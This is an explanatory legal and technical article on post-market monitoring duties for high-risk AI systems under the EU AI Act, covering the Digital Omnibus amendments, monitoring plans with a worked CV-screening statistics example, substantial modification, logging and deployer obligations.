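# Post-market monitoring of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act, and its use as a legal model for transformative AI

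## High-risk AI systems and why the law follows them after sale

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act bans a few practices, requires the makers of chatbots and deepfake tools to disclose the use of AI, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models, which can serve many tasks. Its most detailed rules concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as diagnostic software or programs that rank job applicants. A company that supplies one must show before sale that the system meets a list of requirements, then keep collecting evidence from its use for as long as it stays in service. The legal term for this continuing duty is post-market monitoring.

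About 85% of AI systems face no requirements under the Act, according to an estimate in the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* that dates from the drafting of the law. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules but left most of their substance unchanged.

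### A law built like product-safety law

The Act takes its method from the EU's product safety rules, which have long covered toys, lifts, medical devices and many other goods. Legislators set general requirements, and standards bodies turn them into technical specifications. The manufacturer then demonstrates that the product conforms and puts the CE marking on it, and public inspectors check products on sale. Article 3 of the Act defines many of the same terms that product safety law uses, including conformity assessment, harmonised standard, notified body, withdrawal and recall. The definitions are reprinted in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

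The Act places most duties on providers and deployers. A provider is a company or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer is anyone who uses the system in a professional activity. A firm that writes software to sort job applications is a provider, and an employer that runs the software on its applicants is a deployer. The Act also covers the applicants, as "affected persons". It applies to providers outside the EU if they supply the EU market or if people in the EU use their systems' output.

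The Act takes two more ideas from product law. First, most duties begin when a system is placed on the market, meaning first supplied in the EU, so research and testing before then are largely outside the Act. Second, a system is judged against its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider therefore has some control over the standard by which others judge its product.

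### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 of the Act. One depends on Annex I, a list of existing EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law requires a conformity assessment by an outside body. Software that looks for tumours in medical scans is a typical case. The Omnibus narrowed what counts as a safety component. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only helps the user, saves energy or automates a routine step does not have a safety function just because it is part of a regulated machine.

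Machinery is still formally on this route, but little of the AI Act now applies to it directly. The legislators moved the EU's Machinery Regulation to a different part of Annex I and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements for AI into machinery law instead.

The other route is Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Latvia's central bank, lists the areas as education, employment, policing, the courts, migration, biometrics, critical infrastructure, and access to essential services. Programs that filter job applications or score people's creditworthiness are covered. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines read the employment area broadly, but count AI in critical infrastructure only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the installation,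 which excludes systems that only inform operators or optimise performance.

Article 6(3) also exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only preparatory work. Systems that profile individuals can never use this exemption. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning, and authorities can overrule the provider and fine it if it used the exemption to evade the rules, as the Commission told national delegations in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025).

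Both routes depend on a system's use, not its capability. A simple statistical model that ranks applicants is high-risk, while a far more capable general assistant is in principle not, as long as its provider does not intend it for a listed use. The same applies to AI agents, which are programs that act on their surroundings with some independence. The European Commission does not treat agents as a separate category and applies the ordinary rules for systems and models to them.

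### What the provider must show, and why once is not enough

Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act holds the requirements, in Articles 9 to 15:

- The provider must run a risk management process over the system's whole life, identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reducing them.
- Data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the provider must examine them for bias.
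- Technical documentation must exist before sale, and the provider must keep it up to date.
- The system must be able to record events automatically in logs.
- Deployers must receive instructions clear enough to let them interpret the output and use it properly.
- The design must allow human beings to oversee the system effectively, and to override or stop it.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must reach an appropriate level and stay there throughout the system's life.

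Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that a system meets the requirements on this list. Before selling an Annex III system, the provider usually does this assessment itself. The European Parliament and Council note that outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems.

Even a rigorous check before sale could miss rare faults. Suppose a diagnostic program makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 cases, and the provider tests it on 3,000 independent cases. The probability that the test shows no such error is 0.9999^3,000, or about 74%. Over a million patients, the program would make about a hundred dangerous errors. No practical amount of extra testing would solve this problem for faults that are rare enough, but large-scale use reveals them if someone records the errors.

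Software also changes after sale. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for adaptiveness after deployment, and providers routinely send out updates. The Act deals with this through the concept of "substantial modification", a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Such a change may require a new conformity assessment. In the European Commission's view, other changes in principle have no legal consequences, though the provider of a high-risk system should anticipate them in its risk management.

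A system can also perform worse when nobody has modified it, and this is harder to catch. Suppose a maker tests a program on scans from large university hospitals, and small clinics with older scanners then buy it. The code and intended purpose are the same, so there is no modification to assess, yet the error rate may double. Applicants' CVs, borrowers' habits and the tricks people use to get past a filter also change. Deployers add problems of their own, and the legislators acknowledged in the Omnibus that harmful bias can arise from a deployer's actions as well as from the provider's. Reassessment after a modification catches none of these problems. Only information from actual use can reveal them, which I think is the central reason for the monitoring duty and makes monitoring more than a supplement to the first check.

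### The provider's watch and the authorities' watch

Two kinds of monitoring take place after sale, and their names are easily confused. The first, post-market monitoring, is everything a provider does to gather and review experience from the use of its systems, so that it can identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Article 72, reproduced as amended on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, requires the provider to do this actively and systematically, following a written plan, and to examine, where relevant, how its system interacts with other AI systems.

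National authorities carry out market surveillance. They inspect products, demand documents and order corrections under a 2019 EU regulation that also covers ordinary goods. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now exercises the same powers over some systems built on general-purpose models.

This division makes practical sense. A provider knows its product and can often reach the data, but it has a commercial reason not to look too hard for faults. An authority has no such reason and can compel answers, but it knows little about a given system until a provider, deployer or complainant alerts it. Article 73 gets information to the authorities by requiring providers to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property.

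### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The original date for most of them was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and the Council justified the delay by citing late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The Commission had wanted the rules to start applying once it found that enough standards and guidance were available. Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) recounts.

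The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and the main duties of providers and deployers. It does not cover Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, which are in Chapter IX and follow the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus left that date unchanged. Read literally, the Act has therefore required providers since August 2026 to monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply.

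Some observers read it this way. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital legislation, lists both articles as applicable to Annex I systems since 2 August 2026, and describes this as an earlier start than before. The change in Article 113's wording gives some support to that view. The 2024 version delayed the Annex I classification rule and "the corresponding obligations" anywhere in the Act until August 2027. The Omnibus replaced that phrase with a list of sections that does not include Chapter IX.

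The Commission reads the law differently. It addressed the question in its December 2025 presentation to national delegations, when the Omnibus was still a proposal, using a different provision outside Chapter III (Article 86) as the example. While Section 1 does not apply, Article 6 does not apply, and so no AI system counts as high-risk. Duties elsewhere in the Act may formally apply, the European Commission explained, but "do not yet have practical effect", since nobody is yet subject to them. The adopted text replaced the flexible start with fixed dates but postpones the same three sections, so the reasoning carries over. (One paragraph, Article 6(5), escaped the postponement, but it concerns guidelines that the Commission itself must write.)

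The Commission has the stronger reading, although a presentation is not law and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. Article 72 exists to test compliance with Section 2, which does not yet apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Monitoring requirements in regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* dates the duty to retain logs to December 2027 and August 2028, so on the literal reading providers would have to monitor for more than a year before they had to keep the records that monitoring depends on. The machinery provisions also support the Commission's reading, because the legislators want the machinery versions of Articles 72 and 73 to apply by 2 August 2028, expressly to match the start of the corresponding rules in the AI Act. Latvijas Banka gives the two later dates for incident reporting as well.

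A provider without an Article 72 monitoring system in December 2026 runs little legal risk. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the rules that authorities have enforced since August 2026, which cover general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy, but not high-risk systems. The Commission's guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template, is due only by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk systems come under the rules. So nobody yet has experience of how Articles 72 and 73 work.

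### Systems already on the market

Many systems will stay outside the Act even after those dates. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to the type and model, so one unit on the market before that date is enough to exempt later units. A company that lawfully sells its first copy of a recruitment program in November 2027 may go on selling copies of the same design for years without meeting the high-risk requirements or monitoring the copies under Article 72.

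How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change in design, a term Article 3 does not define. Providers revise AI products often, so a strict reading would end most exemptions fairly soon. A lenient reading would reward providers for leaving old designs in place, even though monitoring should catch the errors such designs make when their environment changes.

Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. The August 2026 version of the Commission's FAQ still gave other dates for existing systems, including 31 December 2030 for public authorities, but Article 111(2) prevails.

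### "Precedent" and "transformative AI"

The AI Act is a legislative model that other lawmakers may copy, adapt or ignore. This makes it a precedent only in a looser sense than lawyers often intend, which is a court decision that later courts must follow. Its appeal will depend on whether it works. Copying has already begun inside the EU, since the Commission must carry the substance of Articles 72 and 73 over into machinery law, but the rules will govern much the same kind of product there.

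Transformative AI means AI able to change society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. It is not a category in EU law, and a system could fit the description without being a safety component or having any use listed in Annex III.

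## The provider's monitoring system and plan

Article 72 sets out the monitoring duty in four paragraphs. It gives no figures, no list of things to measure and no reporting interval, so what the duty requires depends largely on how providers and authorities interpret a few general phrases.

### The wording of Article 72

Article 72(1) requires the monitoring system, meaning the people, procedures and tools that gather evidence from use, to be proportionate to the nature of the technology and to the risks, regardless of the provider's size. A five-person firm whose software reads cancer scans must therefore monitor it more closely than a multinational must monitor software that sorts applications for summer jobs. Article 17, on quality management, does allow for size, and in the Omnibus the European Parliament and Council extended a simplified version of it from microenterprises to all small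 and medium-sized firms. That extension does not change the duties in Article 72.

The core of the duty is in paragraph 2, which requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse relevant data on the system's performance. A provider that only answers complaints is not collecting actively. In recruitment, it would also learn very little, because rejected applicants rarely know why they failed and cannot see how others fared. Systematic collection means at least taking the same measurements at regular intervals, because otherwise nobody can compare one period with the next.

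This duty lasts throughout the system's lifetime. The Act does not define "lifetime", but the natural reading is that monitoring continues for as long as anyone uses the system. A provider may therefore have to monitor a product for years after the last sale, when the product no longer brings in revenue.

The data must allow the provider to evaluate "continuous compliance" with the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, which cover more than error rates. One of those requirements is effective human oversight, so the provider of a CV-screening tool should know how often recruiters depart from its ranking. If they almost never do, the oversight may not be effective.

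Compliance is also hard to test because several of the requirements have no fixed level. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. Because melanoma is very rare in the general population, a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. A provider has to choose which measures to use, how to weigh them against each other, what data to calculate them on and what score is good enough, and each choice determines who bears the errors. No adopted standard, guideline or court ruling defines what is appropriate (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2026). The provider must list and justify its measures in the technical documentation, including the accuracy it expects for particular groups of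 people. Monitoring then compares the system with a benchmark that its own provider wrote, and if the benchmark is vague, no result will fall clearly below it.

In recruitment, employers never find out how well the applicants they turned down would have done the job, so nobody can measure directly how often the tool wrongly rejects applicants. The provider has to use substitutes such as shortlisting rates.

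The duty to analyse interactions with other AI systems matters in recruitment as well. A job-advertising program that changes who sees a vacancy can also change who applies, and applicants who write their CVs with a chatbot change the text the screening tool processes. Either could alter the tool's results even if the tool itself is working properly.

Paragraph 2 exempts sensitive operational data held by deployers that are law-enforcement authorities. Providers may therefore know least about how their systems perform in policing, where an error can lead to an arrest.

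Paragraph 3 makes the plan part of the technical documentation, which is open to the authorities. Members of the public, including rejected applicants and outside researchers, have no right under the Act to read it.

Paragraph 4 lets some providers avoid running two monitoring systems. Makers of products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, may build the Article 72 elements into the monitoring plan they already have under those laws. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance have the same choice for systems under point 5 of Annex III, which includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. The combined plan must achieve an equivalent level of protection, so renaming the existing plan is not enough. The European Parliament and Council treat bias, unpredictable model behaviour and poor robustness as risks specific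 to AI, and the Act addresses them in addition to what product law already requires.

### A fall in one shortlisting rate

Suppose a provider sells a CV-screening tool to fifty employers, and 100 women apply to each in a month. Over the past year the tool has shortlisted 20% of female applicants. This month it shortlists 16%. The provider must decide whether something has changed or the fall is due to chance.

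If the true shortlisting rate is *p*, the observed rate among *n* applicants has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For all fifty employers together, *n* is 5,000 and the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/5,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. A fall of four points is about seven standard errors, which would practically never happen by chance. For a single employer, *n* is 100 and the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or four points, so the same fall is only one standard error. A tool whose true rate was still 20% would shortlist 16 or fewer of 100 women in about one month out of five.

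(The calculation treats applicants as independent and the 20% as exact. If the 20% were itself an estimate from 5,000 applicants, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points, and the fall would still be plain.)

Leaving each employer to watch its own figures would therefore work badly. Suppose each employer raises an alarm when its rate drops by two standard errors, which here means to 12% or lower. If the tool's true rate has fallen to 16%, each employer has about a one-in-six chance of noticing, so eight or nine of the fifty would raise an alarm. About one would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed, and an outsider could hardly tell a real problem from chance. An employer would need about 1,000 female applicants to have a 90% chance of catching the fall, and few employers hire on that scale in a month.

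Only the provider deals with all fifty deployers. This is a good statistical reason to place the monitoring duty on providers, though the deployers hold much of the data.

Pooling figures across employers can also mislead the provider when the mix of applications changes. If half of the women apply to employers where the tool shortlists 30% of them, and half to employers where it shortlists 10%, the overall rate is 20%. If only 30% of the women apply to the first group the next month and 70% to the second, the overall rate drops to 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10%, which is 16%, although the tool treats women at every employer as before. A provider that looked only at the overall rate would search for a fault that does not exist. A change in the mix can also hide a real deterioration. The provider therefore has to keep the figures for each employer and type of job, and adjust the overall rate for changes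 in how applicants are distributed among them.

It also needs the men's rate. If that has also fallen from 20% to 16%, employers may have fewer vacancies. With 5,000 applicants of each sex, the standard error of the gap between the two rates is about 0.8 points, so a four-point gap would almost certainly not be due to chance.

### What a plan should settle beforehand

The plan is most useful if it sets the measures, thresholds and responses before any data arrive. A provider that has already seen the results can choose a threshold just beyond them, or explain away a bad month as an exception. The table below shows what part of the plan might look like for the CV-screening tool. The figures are illustrative, since the Act prescribes none.

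| Pooled monthly figures | Response fixed in the plan |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 female applicants | Draw no conclusion yet; add further months until the number is large enough |
| Women's rate two standard errors or more below 20% | An analyst checks within five working days for data errors, a changed mix of employers and a matching fall among men |
| Gap between men's and women's rates still at least three points wider than before, after those checks | The provider reopens the risk assessment, warns the employers and looks for the cause |
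| Evidence that the tool itself causes the gap | A named manager decides at once whether to correct, disable or withdraw it |

The lowest threshold should prompt only a check. A provider that tests five groups of applicants every month runs sixty tests a year, and a threshold of two standard errors will produce one or two false alarms even if the tool never changes. A plan that required withdrawing the tool after every alarm would be abandoned within a year. But a plan with only a high threshold would let a modest unfairness continue indefinitely, and across thousands of applicants, many people would miss out on an interview because of it.

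None of this proves a breach of the law, because no article sets a minimum shortlisting rate for women. The provider has to interpret the fall to 16%. But it was required to examine its data for bias before sale, and a new gap this large suggests that the findings of that examination no longer hold.

### From the data to a correction

Other articles require the provider to act on monitoring results. Article 9 requires it to reassess the system's risks using monitoring data and to adopt measures against any new ones. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, which is a written set of procedures and responsibilities for running its business. This must include procedures for setting up and maintaining post-market monitoring and for managing changes to the AI system. It also assigns the work in the monitoring plan to named staff and sets deadlines.

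Article 20 is the strictest of them. A provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities. A separate duty requires providers to report serious incidents within fixed deadlines.

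The words "has reason to consider" give the plan's thresholds legal weight. Once a provider's own figures have crossed a threshold it set, it will struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect a problem. This is useful to an authority, but it also gives cautious providers an incentive to set thresholds that their figures will never reach. Article 72 limits this incentive only through its general requirement for data that make an evaluation possible.

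Finding the cause can be the slowest part. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work with software and compliance staff at an Italian bank, divides AI-assisted screening into five stages. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numbers, scores each candidate against the job and produces a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. A fall in women's shortlisting rate could start at any of the first four stages. For example, an update to the extraction stage might make it skip part-time jobs, which more women than men list. A provider that records only the final shortlist would have to reconstruct what happened at the earlier stages.

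The work is harder still if the tool relies on another company's general-purpose model. Punzi and colleagues find that the provider of the recruitment system may then lack technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance, both before sale and during use. The provider still remains responsible. A new version of the underlying model could change a screening tool's scores even if the tool's own code stays the same. A sensible plan therefore includes a fixed set of test CVs, which the provider runs whenever the model supplier announces an update, and at intervals in case an update is not announced.

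### When a changed system needs a new assessment

Suppose the provider traces the fall to the extraction stage and retrains that part of the software. It must then decide whether the retraining is a substantial modification under Article 3(23), meaning an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If so, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with its current users.

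If the fall had come only from a shift in the applicants or the job market, the provider would still have to respond under Articles 9 and 20, but the system would not need a new assessment until someone modified it.

A correction that restores compliance "affects" compliance in the ordinary sense of the word, so a literal reading of the definition makes any such unplanned correction a substantial modification. This is manageable for the provider of a CV-screening tool, which does the conformity assessment itself. Where an outside body must do the assessment, a provider could have to choose between leaving a known fault in place and waiting for approval to fix it. The provider could disable the system in the meantime, but a hospital may not be able to do without it.

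The provider can avoid this problem by describing in its original assessment which changes it expects to make, within what limits and subject to which tests. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) expressly provides that changes the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications. A provider might state that it will retrain the extraction stage every quarter on recent CVs, leave the scoring rules unchanged, and release the result only if the gap between men and women stays below a set figure. Such a commitment belongs with the monitoring plan because both depend on the same measures and thresholds. The weak point is how specific the commitment has to be, because if "the provider may improve the model from time to time" were enough, hardly any update would count as unforeseen.

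A deployer, such as an employer, that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under Article 25 and takes over the provider's duties, including monitoring.

Real cases will seldom be this clear. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital program, licensed to twelve institutions, that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease breaks out and mainly affects older people, so new patients no longer resemble those in the training data. For about a month, the provider repeatedly retrains the model overnight on new hospital data. It also adds explanations of what would have changed a patient's priority, and constraints meant to reduce disparities between age groups. The hospital's own engineers make further changes through a technical interface, outside the provider's direct control. Accuracy stays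 stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians think it is a different system that needs a full reassessment.

One night's retraining may not have been enough to affect compliance, but thirty nights' retraining, together with the new constraints, may well have been. The Act's definition refers to "a change" and gives no rule for adding up small changes. Whether they are counted together determines who pays for a new assessment.

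Under Ferrario's three-part test, a system remains the same over time if it keeps its function, the requirements that define when it works properly, and the level at which it meets them. By this test, the triage program probably became a different system, because the new constraints and explanations altered the requirements, unless the provider had specified such changes in advance. This is close to how the Act treats foreseen changes, and an auditor applying the test would know what to look up. The third part seems too strict because, taken literally, it would count an unmodified system as a different one as soon as its performance drifted. Under the Act, a drifting system is still the same system and its provider must correct it, which is surely more useful.

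In the same paper, Ferrario argues that the Act contains no auditable criterion for deciding when two versions or configurations count as the same system, and largely leaves the matter to product law and standards. The pooled calculation above depends on whether copies used side by side count as the same system. If one employer runs the CV tool with its default settings and another has told it to reject anyone with a gap in employment, their figures come from two rather different filters, and the second may well disadvantage women who have taken time off to raise children. Pooling the figures could hide that disadvantage. A provider should therefore record the version and settings behind every figure it collects, and pool only figures from versions and settings that are alike in relevant respects.

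### From a binding template to a voluntary one

The 2024 version of Article 72(3) would have settled some of these matters centrally. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* preserves the original wording, which required the Commission to adopt, by 2 February 2026, an implementing act containing a template for the plan and a list of the elements it must include. An implementing act is binding law, and a committee of national representatives would have had to vote on this one.

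Before that date arrived, the Commission proposed dropping the harmonised plan. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the Omnibus proposal presents this as a way to give providers more flexibility. The legislators agreed, but required the Commission to issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, after taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, on which the member states sit. Providers must still have a plan, but the binding list of what it must contain is gone.

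The European Parliament and Council give two reasons. They want the Commission to set uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and they expect providers to build monitoring systems suited to their own organisations. This makes sense, because the provider of a program that reads scans can often check its answers against a later biopsy, while the provider of a CV-screening tool has no such result to check against. A form that suited both would have to be very long or very general. Providers that already monitor medical devices also have working plans that a new form might disrupt.

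There is little evidence behind the change, though. The European Commission did no impact assessment for the Omnibus because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. It estimated that the proposal as a whole would save €297 million to €433 million, which gives little indication of the savings from changing the rules on monitoring plans.

The argument against the change is that plans will be weak or too different to compare. One provider of CV-screening software might track the gap between men and women each month against set thresholds, while a competitor might only survey its customers once a year about their satisfaction. Both would have a plan, and an authority challenging the second would have to rely on the general wording of Article 72 rather than a list of required contents. If every plan followed the same pattern, an inspector reviewing thirty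 of them could more easily spot one that left out women.

Research on related questions supports this worry, although it does not address the template itself. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that without clearer guidance on accuracy, compliance could become superficial evaluation, with little attention to the harm a model may do. Ferrario calls for precise, testable statements of intended purpose and standardised reporting that allows comparison over time and between users.

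Losing the list of mandatory elements matters more than losing the binding template. Even with a template, providers could have set lenient thresholds, and they would have been tempted to copy one another's answers. A short list could have required a measure, a threshold, a minimum sample and a response with a deadline for each main risk. Providers would still have chosen the content, and authorities could have compared their plans. The Commission can put such a list in its guidance, but providers will be free to ignore it.

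The Omnibus also left paragraph 4 saying that providers who integrate the Article 72 elements into an existing sectoral plan do so "using the template", although the recitals call the template voluntary. The phrase looks like a remnant of the older text, since it would be odd if makers of medical devices had to follow a form that everyone else could disregard.

### Guidance and standards so far

When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus, it said it was preparing guidelines on post-market monitoring and on substantial modification. As of early December 2026, it appears to have published a draft of neither. It has put other drafts out for consultation, including those on classification and on serious incidents that Latvijas Banka lists. Guidance on the quality system, the risk assessment and how they fit with product law is due by 1 August 2027.

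One technical standard is ready, EN 18286:2026, which sets out a quality management system for providers under Article 17. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, presents it as the first standard in support of the Act. The Commission's decision citing it appeared in the EU's Official Journal and took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Providers that follow a cited standard are presumed to comply with the rules it covers, though they may comply by other means instead. An updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that all the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development in October 2026, after the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

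The contents list of *prEN 18286*, a draft standard on the website of the Greek standards body ELOT, has consecutive clauses on changes to AI systems, post-market monitoring, serious incidents and nonconformities. This matches the order of the steps a provider takes when monitoring reveals a problem. The monitoring clause is about two pages long.

Many companies already hold certificates under an older international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, but it will not do as a substitute. The AI Office indicated in May 2024 that it was not fully aligned with the Act, as adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports. The difference lies in what an auditor examines. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, explain that the older standard concerns how an organisation governs its AI in general, and offers only an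 evaluation of organisational performance where Article 17 calls for post-market monitoring. EN 18286 requires evidence for each AI system in a defined set, from first design to retirement. (They work for BSI, which sells certification, but the distinction follows from the scope of the two documents.)

The new standard changes less for monitoring than CEN-CENELEC suggests when it writes that the standard "changes everything". A management standard can require a provider to have a procedure, follow it and keep records. Naderi and colleagues stress that the new standard is not a risk management standard. Separate drafts will cover risk management, logging, and accuracy and robustness. Rules on how much deterioration is too much would fit best in the accuracy draft, prEN 18229-2. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect that draft to describe how providers should select, measure and document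 their metrics, but to leave the acceptable level to providers and, in the end, to the authorities that check them.

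## How information from use reaches the provider

A provider needs data from use to apply the thresholds in its monitoring plan, and its customers hold most of that data. The fifty employers that use the CV-screening tool, for example, have the applications, the shortlists and the recruiters' decisions. The Act addresses this with rules on automatic logs and on what deployers must monitor and report.

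### What a system must record

A log is a record of events that software writes automatically as it runs. Article 12 requires every high-risk system to be technically capable of logging throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also support the provider's post-market monitoring and the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

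The Act prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that compares faces in camera footage with a database. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. These records can help an investigator find people whom the system wrongly identified. They are much less help in finding people whom it failed to recognise, because the log need not include input that produced no match.

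For other systems, the provider has to work out what to log. aai-institute's technical guide *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The guide suggests that one way to support post-market monitoring is drift detection, which means checking whether conditions in use still resemble those in the training data.

This freedom allows nearly useless logs. If the CV tool recorded only that it processed application 4417 at 09:42 and gave it 58 points, a reviewer could not tell which vacancy the score was for, what the cut-off was or whether a recruiter ever opened the CV. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that such a log may satisfy part of the recording duty and still fail to support human oversight. The paper bases this argument mainly on Article 14, which requires effective oversight, and does not claim that Article 12 itself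 demands more meaningful records. But Article 12 does require logging that facilitates monitoring, which a list of times and scores would hardly do.

A technical standard may narrow the choice of which events to log. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a May draft on logging, has separate clauses on events relevant to risk, substantial modification, post-market monitoring and the deployer's monitoring. According to its introduction, it will set requirements for determining which events to log, so providers will probably get a method rather than a fixed list. The draft refers to an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Neither text was final in June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

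### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The provider will usually control the logs if the CV tool runs on its servers, and the employer will if it has installed the tool on its own computers.

The provider and the deployer must both keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator could therefore have a full description of how a system was supposed to work long after the logs of what it did have been deleted.

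Six months is too short for some uses. If a diagnostic program misses a tumour, the patient may not find out for a year or more. The Act requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, so the provider should keep these logs for longer. However, the Act leaves the provider and the hospital to judge how long. Even in recruitment, a provider needs older data to compare this month's shortlisting rate with last year's, but it can keep monthly totals after it deletes the individual records.

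### What the deployer must do

Article 26(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions for use and, "where relevant", to inform the provider. The instructions must, where relevant, explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. A bank or other financial institution satisfies the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

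Stricter duties apply if the deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must inform the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, without undue delay, and suspend use. A distributor that receives such a warning may itself have a duty to pass it on, but the extra step can delay the warning.

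A deployer that identifies a serious incident, which the Act defines by the resulting harm, must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes on the reporting duties in Article 73, adapted to its position.

The duty to suspend use puts the decision with the party that can usually stop the system fastest. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, analysed some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, which two language models coded independently under a fixed protocol, and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. This figure probably overstates how rarely people intervene, because a system stopped early may never cause a recorded incident. The missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. A recruitment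 tool belongs mainly with the cases where legal authority was missing, and Article 26(5) supplies some of that authority. The provision does not state when the employer may resume using the tool. Perez found the same omission more widely in a survey of forty AI governance instruments.

### Routine figures and unwilling deployers

A provider mostly needs routine data rather than warnings or incident reports. To notice a slow fall in women's shortlisting rate, for example, it needs monthly figures from employers that have seen nothing wrong. Article 72 refers only to data that "may be provided by deployers" or collected from other sources. Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform providers "in accordance with Article 72", so it depends on the same "may". A provider could argue that whatever its monitoring plan needs is "relevant" and that employers must supply it. That reading would make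 the scheme work better, but it strains the ordinary meaning of "may".

The safer remedy is the licence contract, which can specify the figures, the format and the dates. The Act does not require such a contract between provider and deployer, although Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between a provider and its component suppliers. The provider can also rely on the instructions for use. If these require recruiters to read twenty rejected CVs in full each month, an employer whose recruiters never do so breaches Article 26 as well as any contract. It is less clear that the instructions could oblige the employer to send the results to the provider, since the Act defines instructions for use as information about a system's intended purpose and proper use.

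The provider does not need figures from every employer. Ten employers with 100 female applicants each would supply the 1,000 or so applications needed for a 90% chance of noticing a fall from 20% to 16%. With only three such employers, the provider would be more likely to miss the fall than to notice it. Employers who volunteer figures may be the ones who already use the tool most carefully, so a provider that relies on volunteers should choose some employers at random and offer them a discount for taking part.

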